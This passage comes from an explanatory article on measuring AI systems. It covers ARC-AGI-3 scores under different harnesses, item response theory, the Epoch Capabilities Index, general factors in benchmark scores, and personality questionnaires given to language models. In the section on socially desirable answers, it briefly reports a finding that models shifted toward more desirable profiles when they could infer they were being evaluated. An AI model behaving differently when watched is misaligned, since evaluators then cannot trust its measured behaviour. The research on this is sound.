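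The best model at the release of ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In the next generation, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on environments that are not public, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's page on that model. On 3 September, ARC Prize's page *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave GPT-6 Astra two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

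The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes the game to a model and keeps track of what has happened. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the Standard harness carries forward notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's own reasoning from earlier turns and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its work. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models.

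Whether 99.9% is also a fair score depends on what counts as the test taker. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a whole system with its built-in tools, because people will use it in that form. They admit that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. A harness that manages memory in any game seems a reasonable part of the system, but one written for a particular game raises the same problem as the specialised programs. The Decoder reports an experiment in which Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known environment with a hand-built harness.

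The same caution applies to the public demonstration games, which developers can study for as long as they like. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system that scored 100% on them on 29 July. Days earlier, the best verified score on hidden games was about 30%.

By Chollet's own argument, even a high score on hidden games does not quite prove efficient learning, because developers had months to train models on similar games and the score does not count that practice. But the models had to work out rules and goals they had not seen, which is much more than Sanghi's program did.

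### Item response theory

A percentage score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were. A model that scores 60% on an easy test may be weaker than one that scores 40% on a hard test. Item response theory deals with this by estimating the test takers' ability and the items' difficulty together, on the same scale.

Let $\theta$ be a test taker's ability, $b$ an item's difficulty and $P$ the probability of a correct answer. $P$ should rise with the difference $\theta - b$. But a straight line will not do, because it would eventually go below 0 or above 1. The odds of success, $P/(1-P)$, can take any positive value, and the logarithm of the odds can take any value at all. The two-parameter model assumes that this logarithm rises in a straight line:

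$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a(\theta - b)$$

The slope $a$ is called the item's discrimination. To find $P$, we first remove the logarithm:

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = e^{a(\theta-b)}$$

Solving for $P$ then gives

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

A test taker with ability $\theta = 1$ has a probability of $P = 1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, of correctly answering an item with discrimination $a = 1$ and difficulty 0. If the item's difficulty is 2, the probability is $P = 1/(1+e^{1})$, or 27%. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is always 50%. If both items had $a = 2$, the probabilities would be 88% and 12%, so items with higher discrimination more sharply separate test takers whose ability is close to the item's difficulty.

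In practice, we see only the answers and have to estimate everything else from them. Suppose someone solves the item with difficulty 0 and fails the one with difficulty 2, both with $a = 1$. If $\theta$ is 1, the probability of this pattern is 0.73 × 0.73, or 0.53. If $\theta$ is 0 or 2, it is 0.44. The best estimate is therefore 1. With many test takers and items, a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that make the whole table of answers most probable.

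Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty. The zero point is therefore a convention, and so is the size of the unit.

The simple version of the model also assumes that all the answers depend on a single ability. A leaked question breaks this assumption, since a weak language model that has memorised the answer will solve it as easily as a strong one. Such a question may have an unusually low slope.

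### The Epoch Capabilities Index

AI researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. A benchmark stops being informative once the best models solve nearly all of it, so researchers move to a harder one. Models released a few years apart may therefore have no useful benchmark in common. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index.

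The index uses the same S-shaped curve, but with whole benchmarks in place of single items:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

$C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ is its slope. The left side is now the share of the benchmark that the model should solve. On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores rise quickly over a small range of capability, so models soon score near the maximum.

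The curve can be used to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose, for example, that all slopes are 1. Model A scores 50% on an old benchmark, so its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on the old benchmark, which puts it 2 units above A, and 12% on a new one, which puts the new benchmark 2 units above B. Model C scores 50% on the new benchmark, so it is 4 units above A. This comparison depends on B, so an error in either of B's scores shifts it. Epoch has many models that link benchmarks in this way, which reduces the effect of any one error.

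Epoch AI gives o1-mini, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, an index value of 136.6 for September 2024 (90% confidence interval 133.0 to 138.0), and gives o3 a value of 147.1 for April 2025. Since September 2024, the highest value has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning.

Epoch's page on GPT-6 Astra put the frontier at 167 in September 2026. Globaia, an outside site that charts Epoch's data, puts it at 174 in November 2026, for Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch recalculates the whole scale as it adds models and benchmarks, so the 7-point difference is not an exact measure of progress. Globaia's chart puts GPT-4 at 122, while an earlier Epoch table put it at 125.8.

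The index has no norm group, so a value of 174 does not by itself show how a model compares with people. A single number is also a good summary only if the benchmarks mostly measure the same thing. If some models were excellent at mathematics and poor at writing code, and others the reverse, a single number would hide the difference.

### A general factor in models' scores

Factor analysis can test that assumption. It starts with a table of many models' scores on many tests and asks whether a few unobserved factors could explain the correlations between the tests. With a single factor $g$, the standardised score on test $i$ is

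$$x_i = \lambda_i g + e_i$$

where $\lambda_i$, the loading, is how strongly the test reflects the factor, and $e_i$ is whatever is particular to that test. If these leftover parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 should have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The factor accounts for the average of the squared loadings, here about 65% of the variance.

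Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), looked for such a factor in the scores of 591 language models. They found one, as well as a smaller factor for knowledge, reading and writing. The main factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 66% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, with a single factor accounting for 75% of the variance.

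Other results are less clear. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models, which found separate and only moderately correlated factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that one component explains 90% of the variance in five benchmarks, but the sample had only 19 models. The percentage comes from principal component analysis, which counts variance specific to each test as well as shared variance, and so tends to give higher figures than factor analysis. The same paper found a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a difficult knowledge test.

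Galatzer-Levy and colleagues argue that the pattern of positive correlations breaks down once perceptual reasoning is included, because the models did so badly on it. But a low average doesn't imply a low correlation, since two tests could correlate perfectly even if every model scored 90 points lower on one than on the other. Among the six models that took all three parts of the WAIS, the verbal and perceptual scores correlate at about 0.5, and the working-memory and perceptual scores at about −0.1. Six models, many of them near the top or bottom of the scale, are too few to settle the question.

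Even the large samples are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because models are not independent of one another. Many are versions of the same base model, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text with similar methods. A formula from survey research gives a rough idea of the effect. If $n$ models fall into families of $m$ members, and $r$ is the correlation within a family, they carry about as much information as

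$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent models. With 600 models in families of 30 and a correlation of 0.8, that is about 25. These numbers are only an illustration, but a study that treats closely related models as separate cases will overstate its certainty.

Differences in size and training between models can also produce a general factor. In a group of children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, larger models with more training tend to do better on everything, so their scores on different tests correlate. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters, the adjustable values learned in training, tended to have higher general factor scores, although with diminishing returns.

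The remedy is to compare models of similar size and training. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.82, and each correlates at 0.85 with the amount of computation used in training. The correlation between the tests falls to 0.35 when computation is held constant. A factor that still appeared among such models would be better evidence that their abilities are correlated for some reason other than scale.

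*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes further and claims that a general factor in models has nothing in common with the human one. It attributes the factor to training data, architecture, prompts and how models split text into pieces. These influences are plausible, but the paper presents this explanation as a "theorem" without deriving it. The causes of human *g* are also disputed, and correlations alone cannot identify the cause of either factor.

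A general factor is still useful for prediction. If a new model resembles those already tested, its scores on a few benchmarks can largely predict its scores on others, which is what a single index needs. The prediction is less reliable for a system built in a new way and for abilities the usual benchmarks do not cover. Ilić and Gignac also ask in their title whether the factor indicates general intelligence or only achievement, meaning skill at material the models had already learned. Correlations between scores on familiar kinds of question cannot answer this, because broader training would raise all the scores together, much as greater intelligence would.

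## Personality and value questionnaires given to language models

A personality questionnaire has no answer key, so a language model's rating of an item such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative" does not show whether the model understood it. The rating also depends on how the researcher obtains it. A person ticks a box between "disagree strongly" and "agree strongly", but a language model calculates probabilities for pieces of text, which the researcher has to turn into a rating.

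### Three ways to get a rating

Pellert and colleagues distinguish masked-word prediction, next-word prediction and zero-shot classification.

Masked-word prediction suits models such as BERT, which were trained to fill in blanks. The researcher turns a questionnaire item into a sentence with a gap, such as "I am ___ talkative", and compares the probabilities of "always" and "never" filling it. Bao (2024) built a method on this principle and tried it in 15 studies, some on attitudes and social stereotypes. Masked-word prediction is awkward to use with inventories whose response options are whole phrases.

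Next-word prediction suits models such as GPT, which continue a text from left to right. The researcher writes the item and the rating scale, and the model supplies the answer. Suppose the model gives "4" a probability of 0.40 and "2" a probability of 0.10. If the software picks the answer at random using these probabilities, the model will answer 4 in about four runs out of ten and 2 in about one. If the software always picks the most probable word, the model will give the same answer each time.

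Zero-shot classification uses models trained to predict whether one statement follows from another. For example, "A man is playing a guitar" entails "A man is playing an instrument" and contradicts "Nobody is playing music". "Zero-shot" means that the model has not been trained on the task it is given, in this case filling in questionnaires. Pellert and colleagues paired each item with every response option and recorded the model's probability that the item entailed the option.

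They chose this method because next-word models can answer differently from run to run and are sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt. They left out GPT-3, GPT-4 and ChatGPT for the same reasons, and because outsiders could not run them on their own computers. OpenAI might filter a model's answers without documenting it, and researchers might not know which version they were testing. All the models in the study were openly available, so anyone can repeat the analysis on exactly the same ones.

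The stronger objection is that a researcher with access to the model's word probabilities does not need to sample words, which is where the randomness comes from. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) rank the probabilities of the possible ratings instead of letting the model write an answer.

Zero-shot classification also changes the task. People describe themselves when they complete an inventory, whereas these models scored how well a statement and a response option fit together, not whether the model itself was, for example, talkative. The result may therefore depend more on how the model interprets a sentence than on how it would behave in a conversation, which most of these models were not built to hold.

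### From probabilities to a trait score

Suppose the five options, from "disagree strongly" (1) to "agree strongly" (5), receive probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25. A natural way to get a single rating is to weight each option by its probability:

$$1(0.05)+2(0.10)+3(0.20)+4(0.40)+5(0.25)=3.70$$

If the item is "is talkative", the 3.70 counts towards extraversion unchanged. If the item is "is reserved", agreement means less extraversion, so the tester subtracts the rating from 6, which gives 2.30. Such items are called reverse-keyed. The trait score is the average across all the items for that trait.

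Pellert and colleagues write that they combined the models' responses using each inventory's standard scoring rules. Such rules cover how to reverse and combine items, but not how to convert probabilities into a rating, because a human respondent gives only one answer per item. The weighted average is one way to do this. Another is to take the most probable option, which here would give a 4, or a 2 after reversal.

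Reverse-keyed items help correct for a model's tendency to agree with everything. If a model gives the probabilities above for both "is talkative" and "is reserved", it scores 3.70 on the first item and, after reversal, 2.30 on the second. These average 3.00, the middle of the scale, so the model does not look extraverted merely because it agrees a lot.

A model can score 3.00 by spreading its probability evenly over the five options, putting it all on the neutral one, or splitting it equally between the two extremes. Only the full set of probabilities distinguishes these cases. Pellert and colleagues saw no obvious splits between extremes in their examples, even though they had not given the models the order of the options. They took this as early evidence of consistency that needed further study.

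### What the five questionnaires showed

Pellert and colleagues tested six English-language models related to BERT. They gave a German version of the personality inventory to three models, including two multilingual ones that they had also tested with the English version.

Pellert and colleagues gave language models the Big Five Inventory in English and German. Its 44 items measure openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions). The models' English profiles were similar, with high agreeableness and extraversion and low neuroticism, and the researchers considered them balanced and well adjusted. The German profiles varied more. A multilingual version of DeBERTa scored higher on agreeableness, openness and extraversion in English than in German, possibly because of the translation of the items or differences between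 the English and German training texts.

The Short Dark Tetrad has 28 items, seven for each of four undesirable traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others), narcissism, psychopathy (lack of empathy) and sadism. Most models scored between 2 and 3 on its five-point scale, but DistilRoBERTa and BART scored high on narcissism. Pellert and colleagues note that the scores are within the normal human range. However, a model that spread its probabilities fairly evenly would also score near 3, so these results are only weak evidence that the models lack dark traits.

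The Revised Portrait Values Questionnaire uses 57 short portraits of people to measure basic values such as achievement, security and tradition. Most models gave low ratings to most values, and the multilingual DeBERTa gave them all nearly the same rating. Low ratings on everything probably reflect how a model uses the scale, so the differences within a profile are more informative. For example, DistilRoBERTa scored low on nearly everything except hedonism and stimulation.

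This questionnaire has two versions, identical except that one describes men and the other women. Comparing them is the best-controlled part of the study, because any flaw in the elicitation method affects both versions. Most of the differences were small. The largest was in DeBERTa, which scored noticeably higher on achievement in the male version. The press release, idw's *Study Shows that Language-Based AI Models Have Hidden Morals and Values* (2024), makes the finding sound stronger by reporting that some models emphasise achievement for men, while security and tradition dominate for women, without mentioning that most of the differences were small.

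The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much weight people give to different moral concerns. The models scored higher than politically moderate Americans on authority, loyalty to one's group and purity, which conservatives usually emphasise more. The scoring may have contributed to this, because a model whose probabilities were spread evenly across the answers would score higher than the Americans on any concern they rated below the middle of the scale.

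The Gender/Sex Diversity Beliefs Scale covers beliefs such as whether people of the same gender are much alike. All the models' answers leaned towards the view that they are, and the answers tended to disagree with statements that there are many gender identities.

Pellert and colleagues described the models as "mere prediction machines" and their traits as mostly metaphorical. They acknowledged that nobody had yet established how such traits influence what a model does in real applications, and they called for more work on reliability and validity. Jung, Lutz and colleagues later examined both in 17 models in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*

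A web tool now lets anyone apply the entailment method to a suitable public model. It offers questionnaires on anxiety, depression, sexism and the Big Five, among others, and reports each score relative to the average of the other models tested. It also ranks the models from best to worst, based on which scores its developers consider desirable. They prefer low anxiety, high compassion, and openness and extraversion close to the average, and they state that these choices are subjective.

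### An earlier test of GPT-3

In 2022, Miotto and colleagues gave GPT-3 a 60-item version of the HEXACO personality inventory, before Pellert and colleagues gave such an inventory to a language model. HEXACO measures six traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness.

Later papers describe the outcome differently. Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2026) write in *Applying psychometrics to large language model simulated populations* that GPT-3's results resembled those of human samples when it had access to its previous answers. Serapio-García and colleagues report an inconsistent pattern in its answers to HEXACO and a values survey. Both descriptions could be right, because a model's average scores can resemble people's even if its answers to related items are not as consistent with one another as people's are.

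Pellert's article does not cite this test, although a single study from 2022 would hardly affect its claim about the field's history.

### Changing the respondent with a prompt

Serapio-García and colleagues tested 18 models on a much larger scale. Their main instrument was the IPIP-NEO, a 300-item inventory of the Big Five, and they added the 44-item Big Five Inventory and 11 tests of related attributes. Whereas GPT-3 had been given its previous answers, they presented every item separately, so a model's earlier answers could not influence later ones. A person, by contrast, may remember agreeing that she is talkative and keep her later answers consistent with that.

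Each model took the tests 1,250 times, with a different prompt each time. The prompt told the model to answer in a way that matched one of 50 short self-descriptions, with details such as a favourite food or a mother who works at a bank. Each self-description appeared with 25 combinations of instructions and rating-scale wording. In effect, each model supplied answers for 1,250 respondents, whereas each of Pellert's models was a single respondent. This variation allowed the researchers to calculate correlations between tests within one model, as psychologists do within a group of people.

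They then tried to change the models' personalities. Their prompts used 104 trait adjectives and could set a trait at any of nine levels. A prompt for high extraversion might describe the respondent as very talkative and energetic, while one for low extraversion might use "quiet" and "shy". They changed traits one at a time and several together. They could shape the models' scores to imitate particular human profiles, and the changes also showed up in social media posts that a model wrote.

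The posts matter because a change in questionnaire scores alone would prove little. A model told that it is talkative can agree just by repeating the prompt, but to write a recognisably extraverted post it has to apply the description to a new task.

Even so, the results show which personalities a model can imitate when told to, rather than which one it usually displays. Its usual personality is also hard to measure, because every test needs a prompt and any prompt may affect the answers. A company that sells a chatbot can partly avoid this difficulty by testing it with the instructions it will be given in the product, though the scores would then describe the product rather than the underlying model.

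### Chat models that decline to answer

Chat models, which are given extra training to be helpful assistants, often will not rate themselves. In *AIPsychoBench*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six chat models 777 questions from 21 psychological scales. They ran the tests five times, with randomness in the models' output set as low as possible, and used GPT-4o to check whether each rating matched the model's explanation of it.

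These are the percentages of valid answers to the original questions, with no added instructions:

| Model | Valid answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 87.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.59 |
| GLM-4 | 78.71 |
| GPT-4o | 63.71 |
| GPT-4 | 56.52 |
| Claude 3.5 | 49.94 |
| Average | 70.12 |

Xie and colleagues attribute the missing answers to training that makes models objective and neutral. A model asked what it prefers to do at parties might reply that an AI assistant cannot attend them, or that making new friends and talking to old ones are equally valuable. The first reply is arguably correct, since the question assumes a social life that the model does not have.

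Missing answers can also distort the scores. A model may answer harmless items about sociability but refuse those about losing its temper. Its profile is then based only on the items its training allowed it to answer, so two models' profiles may come from different questions.

Xie and colleagues also translated the scales into seven other languages. Scores on 43 of the 112 attributes measured differed from the English scores by 5 to 20.2% of the maximum. On a five-point scale, a difference of 20% is one point. The largest difference was on a subscale about basing one's self-worth on God's love, where the models scored 20.2% higher in Arabic. They scored 8.2% higher on extraversion in Russian and 6.4% lower on optimism in Japanese.

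For this comparison, the researchers added an instruction that encouraged the models to answer. In English, this instruction raised some scores by an average of 3.3% and lowered others by an average of 2.1%. A difference of 20% between languages is therefore much larger than the effect of a change in the prompt, while a difference of 5 or 6% is not much larger.

Mercer and colleagues had far fewer missing answers when they asked GPT-4 to play characters. They were trying to recreate a 2004 study behind the HEXACO inventory, in which 310 people rated themselves on 1,710 adjectives. GPT-4 first wrote biographies for 310 characters, with occupations that roughly matched the 2021 census of England and Wales. It then rated each character on every adjective, using a nine-point scale, and explained each rating. Apart from one adjective that a content filter often blocked, only 66 of about half a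 million ratings were missing. GPT-4 may have answered more often because it had a character with a job and hobbies to answer for, but the study did not test this.

The characters differed from one another less than real people do. All 310 gave the same rating for "adulterous", "flammable", "homicidal", "illiterate", "lewd", "murderous" and "sadistic". Mercer and colleagues think safety training is the likely reason, because it discourages models from saying anything inappropriate. This is plausible for "homicidal", but it isn't needed to explain the identical ratings for "flammable", which does not describe anyone's personality.

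When the researchers looked for six underlying factors in the ratings, three resembled the human traits of honesty-humility, extraversion and agreeableness, while the other three were not very coherent. The adjectives also loaded more strongly on their factors than in the human study, with a highest loading of 0.91 compared with 0.66. GPT-4's characters were thus more consistent than real people, which makes them less realistic as a simulation.

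### Where a model's traits might come from

Pellert and colleagues assume that models "inadvertently but inevitably" absorb traits from their training texts. They reason that these texts contain traces of their many authors' personalities, values and beliefs, and that a model learns these traces along with the language. The traits may then affect what the model writes. The researchers list parts of this account among their untested assumptions and suggest comparing models that differ only in their training texts.

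The differences between languages fit this account, because Arabic texts may well mention God's love more often than English ones. But the translated items could also differ in meaning or tone, so the differences do not confirm it.

It is harder to explain how training on text by millions of authors with different personalities could give a model a single personality. To predict text well, a model has to continue the writing of both shy and outgoing authors. It may therefore learn to imitate many personalities without settling on one, which would explain why a few adjectives in a prompt can change its scores so much. Its questionnaire profile would then depend on which personality the prompt leads it to imitate.

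A model could rate "talkative" and "outgoing" alike simply because the words have similar meanings, and its answers would then look like those of a person with a stable level of extraversion, even if it had no such trait. Hommel and Arslan (2025) had a language model predict from wording alone how people's answers to questionnaire items would correlate. For new items, its accuracy was 0.59 for pairs of items and 0.84 for pairs of scales, where 1 would be perfect. *What are we really measuring?* describes similar results from more than a decade ago, obtained with simpler programs that used only data on which words occur together.

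Similarity in meaning explains why a model's ratings of related items are similar, but not why they are high or low. It is equally consistent with a model rating itself 2 on both adjectives or 5 on both. The high agreeableness and low neuroticism of Pellert's models need a further explanation, such as the training texts or a tendency to link pleasant statements with agreement.

Later training makes the origin of a trait even harder to establish. Ye and colleagues distinguish base models, which have only learned to predict text, from fine-tuned models, which have also learned from human examples or feedback to follow instructions and respect human values. Even Pellert's models were further trained to judge entailment, which may have affected their ratings. Chat models are trained directly on how to behave, so a low neuroticism score may come from the calm tone their developers rewarded rather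 than from the text they first learned from.

Serapio-García and colleagues found stronger evidence that personality scores were reliable and valid for larger models and for those fine-tuned to follow instructions. The most dependable scores therefore often come from models whose developers have done the most to shape their behaviour. A researcher could give the same questionnaire to a base model and its fine-tuned version to see what the later training changed. However, the base model might rate items erratically because it is worse at following the instructions, so the difference in scores might not be due to personality alone.

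## Experiments on whether the questionnaires are reliable and valid for models

Psychologists test a new questionnaire on people before accepting it. Small changes in wording should not alter the scores much, answers to items about the same trait should agree, and the scores should be consistent with other tests and with how people behave. The inventories in the previous section passed such checks with human respondents, but this does not guarantee that they work for language models.

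Jung and colleagues ran several of these checks on 17 models, most of them openly available and trained to follow instructions. They used three tests:

- **The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory** has 22 statements, such as "Women are too easily offended."
- **The Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale** has eight questions about Black people in the United States, such as whether they have gotten less than they deserve.
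- **The Moral Foundations Questionnaire**, which Pellert and colleagues had also used, has 30 items on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

They gave the models one item at a time and repeated each test five times to allow for randomness in the answers.

### Rewording items and reversing the options

Jung and colleagues changed the tests in three ways. They reworded every item, so that "Women exaggerate problems they have at work" became "Women tend to dramatize the professional issues they face." They listed the answer options in the opposite order. They also replaced the colon after "Your answer" with a question mark. Averaging their results over the 17 models gives these percentages of unchanged answers:

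| Change | Sexism | Racism | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded items | 57 | 62 | 63 |
| Reversed options | 65 | 62 | 58 |
| Question mark for colon | 92 | 89 | 88 |

Rewording the items and reversing the answer options had similar effects on the models, but Jung and colleagues considered only the effect of rewording acceptable, because people also change some answers when an item is reworded. The researchers gave both wordings to 144 Americans, and most models were about as consistent as these people. Earlier research found that reversing the options hardly affects people's answers. After the reversal, Llama 3.1 8B kept only 27% of its answers on the sexism test, and Gemma 3 1B kept none on the racism test. This could happen if a model picked options by their position in the list.

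Jung and colleagues called the overall reliability moderate. Their measure is strict, because a move from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree" counts as much as a move from one end of the scale to the other. Total scores may therefore be steadier than single answers. Some answers might also have changed if the researchers had repeated the same prompt, since the models' output was partly random.

Larger models were more consistent in some families. After the reversal, Llama 3.1 70B kept 78% of its answers on the sexism test, nearly three times as many as the 8B version. But on the morality test, the largest Qwen 2.5 model kept 47% and the smallest kept 45%.

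### Agreement bias

Agreement bias, or acquiescence, is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for the size of this bias in people.

Reverse-keyed items offset this tendency. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to every item on an extraversion scale scores 4 if agreement always means more extraversion, but 3 if half of the items are reverse-keyed.

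The general case takes only a little algebra. Put all ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $t$ be the trait level and $b$ the bias towards agreement. The rating of an ordinary item is $t+b$. The rating of a reverse-keyed item is $(1-t)+b$, which becomes $t-b$ after reversal. If a share $p$ of the items is reverse-keyed, the trait score $T$ is

$$T=(1-p)(t+b)+p(t-b)=t+(1-2p)b$$

The bias cancels only when $p$ is one half. Scoring the ordinary and the reverse-keyed items separately gives $t+b$ and $t-b$, which differ by $2b$. In the example, a 4 out of 5 corresponds to 0.75, so the two scores are 0.75 and 0.25, and $b$ is 0.25.

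*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compares the two scores for 56 models and for the average human respondent. It concludes that response bias, rather than a trait, governs the models' apparent consistency. Reverse-keyed items often contain a "not", which models handle unreliably, but misreading does not appear to explain the difference. Leaving out the items with a "not" in a 300-item Big Five inventory changed the correlations between ordinary and reverse-keyed items by no more than 0.08. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, had already found that models respond to reverse-keyed items differently from people.

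A model can also lean towards disagreement, which makes $b$ negative. Braun tested 37,975 variations of questions and found that models leaned towards "no" in English. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no". Both studies used yes-or-no questions, and many of Braun's were about legal texts, so the same models might lean differently when they rate statements about themselves.

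Balancing a questionnaire prevents a false high score, but the score still does not measure a trait if the model's answers do not depend on the content of the items, so the 3 in the example is not evidence of moderate extraversion. Many tests are not balanced. Only 6 of the 22 items on the sexism inventory are reverse-keyed. None of the 30 items on the morality questionnaire are, so a model that agrees with everything would appear to care strongly about all five moral concerns.

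### Socially desirable answers

Balanced items do not correct for a respondent who picks the more admirable answer. She will agree that she is tidy and disagree that she is lazy, and so look conscientious on both kinds of item.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers wrote 50 character descriptions with known Big Five profiles and had each model answer as every character, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the second instruction made the characters appear more agreeable, conscientious, extraverted and open, and less neurotic. All 45 differences, five for each model, were statistically significant.

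They measured each effect by dividing the average change in a trait score by the standard deviation of the changes. If the instruction raises agreeableness by 0.6 on average and the standard deviation is 0.4, the effect is 1.5. A small average change can therefore count as a large effect if the change is nearly the same for every character.

To make faking harder, the researchers also arranged the same 60 statements in 30 pairs. Each pair contained two almost equally desirable statements about different traits, and the model had to judge which described the character better and by how much. Counting the choices would give every character the same total across the traits, so no character could score high on all of them. Okada and colleagues avoided this with a form of item response theory that estimates each trait from the comparisons.

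With the pairs, only 4 of the 45 differences remained significant. The scores matched the characters' assigned profiles less closely than the ordinary ratings did, although most of the correlations were still at least 0.50. The weaker match may be partly due to having fewer answers, 30 instead of 60.

The experiment shows that models can present a more desirable profile on request, and that the questionnaire's format limits how far they can do so. It does not show whether they also do so without being asked. Okada and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues, which found that models shifted towards desirable profiles when they could infer that they were being evaluated. If the "honest" answers already contain such a shift, comparing the two instructions would not detect it.

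### Whether the items form the expected traits

When psychologists apply factor analysis to people's answers to a Big Five inventory, they find five groups of related items. Sühr and colleagues used prompts to steer models towards different personalities and analysed the answers in the same way. The items did not separate clearly into the five human traits.

Mercer and colleagues partly recovered human traits in their 310 GPT-4 characters. Three of their six factors resembled human traits. To check how well the items in each factor went together, they calculated Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1 and is usually considered acceptable above 0.70. The three human-like factors had alphas between 0.91 and 0.97. The other three had negative alphas, which means that items grouped together tended to correlate negatively. Which human traits appeared depended on how many factors the researchers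 looked for, since looking for seven also produced groups resembling emotionality and a lack of conscientiousness.

Li and colleagues obtained much more consistent results in the March 2026 study of product recommendations on Amazon. The survey's 13 statements form scales for usefulness, ease of use and the intention to buy again. GPT-4o's alphas were between 0.91 and 0.96, higher than those of the 248 people who took the same survey. The alphas for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 also exceeded 0.70 on every scale, but Llama 2's was only 0.41 for the intention to buy again.

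The way the researchers collected the answers probably contributed to this. Each model gave nearly the same answers every time, so there was too little variation to analyse. They therefore started each of 500 runs per model with a randomly chosen statement and a random rating. The model then rated the remaining statements one by one, with all the earlier ratings in its context.

If the random start includes the opinion that recommendations are not enjoyable, a model that continues in the same spirit will give low ratings for usefulness. In another run, it may start from the opposite opinion and give high ratings. The alpha will be high because the model is consistent within each run, even though it has no stable opinion across runs. All 13 statements are also worded positively, so agreement bias could contribute, but it cannot explain everything because the models' answers still distinguished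 the three scales.

In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by asking for each rating in a separate conversation. They had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposites, such as emotional and logical, and compared the results with people's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. Traits correlated in the proprietary models' ratings much as they do in the characters' ratings. The models' closest matches included Data, the android in *Star Trek*. The openly available models gave weaker and sometimes contradictory profiles.

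A model in this study could not copy its earlier answers, but it could still have learned from its training text which traits usually go together in a character.

### Agreement with other tests

A good measure of extraversion should agree with other measures of extraversion, so Serapio-García and colleagues gave their models a second Big Five inventory. Jung and colleagues counted 8 of the 18 models as having high reliability and validity.

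Mercer and colleagues compared the factors from their adjective ratings with the characters' scores on a 100-item HEXACO inventory. Ignoring the sign, which depends on how a factor is labelled, the average correlation was 0.77 when GPT-4 filled in the inventory, 0.75 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.71 for Phi-4, but only 0.22 for Llama 3.2. GPT-4's correlations ranged from 0.93 for conscientiousness to 0.45 for openness.

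*MindShift* (2025) reports good results for the MMPI, a long questionnaire that clinicians use to assess personality and mental disorders. The researchers prompted models with descriptions meant to raise or lower particular scores. In large instruction-trained models, strong descriptions moved the scores in the expected direction in 95 to 100% of cases. The MMPI also has a built-in scale that detects inconsistent answers. Models that passed this check had good alphas, while those that failed it gave untrustworthy profiles. Researchers could use this scale to decide which models' answers to exclude.

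Jung and colleagues looked for relationships between different attributes that psychologists had already found in people. All three correlations had the expected sign:

- Models with higher racism scores tended to have higher sexism scores (0.47).
- Models that valued authority more tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection (0.43).
- Models that valued fairness more tended to score lower on hostile sexism, the view that women try to control men (−0.37).

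These results are imprecise because there were only 17 models. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.47 in a sample of this size runs from roughly 0 to 0.8. Agreement bias could also have produced the link between authority and benevolent sexism. None of the authority items is reverse-keyed, and only 3 of the 11 items on benevolent sexism are, so a model that agrees with more items will tend to score higher on both. Agreement bias is less likely to explain the negative correlation between fairness and hostile sexism, because it would push both scores up.

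### Whether the answers predict behaviour

The studies above mostly compare answers with other answers. Jung and colleagues also compared each test with a task that people might really give a model:

- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers compared how often gender-stereotyped words appeared.
- For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users moving to large American cities, and the researchers compared how well-off those neighbourhoods were.
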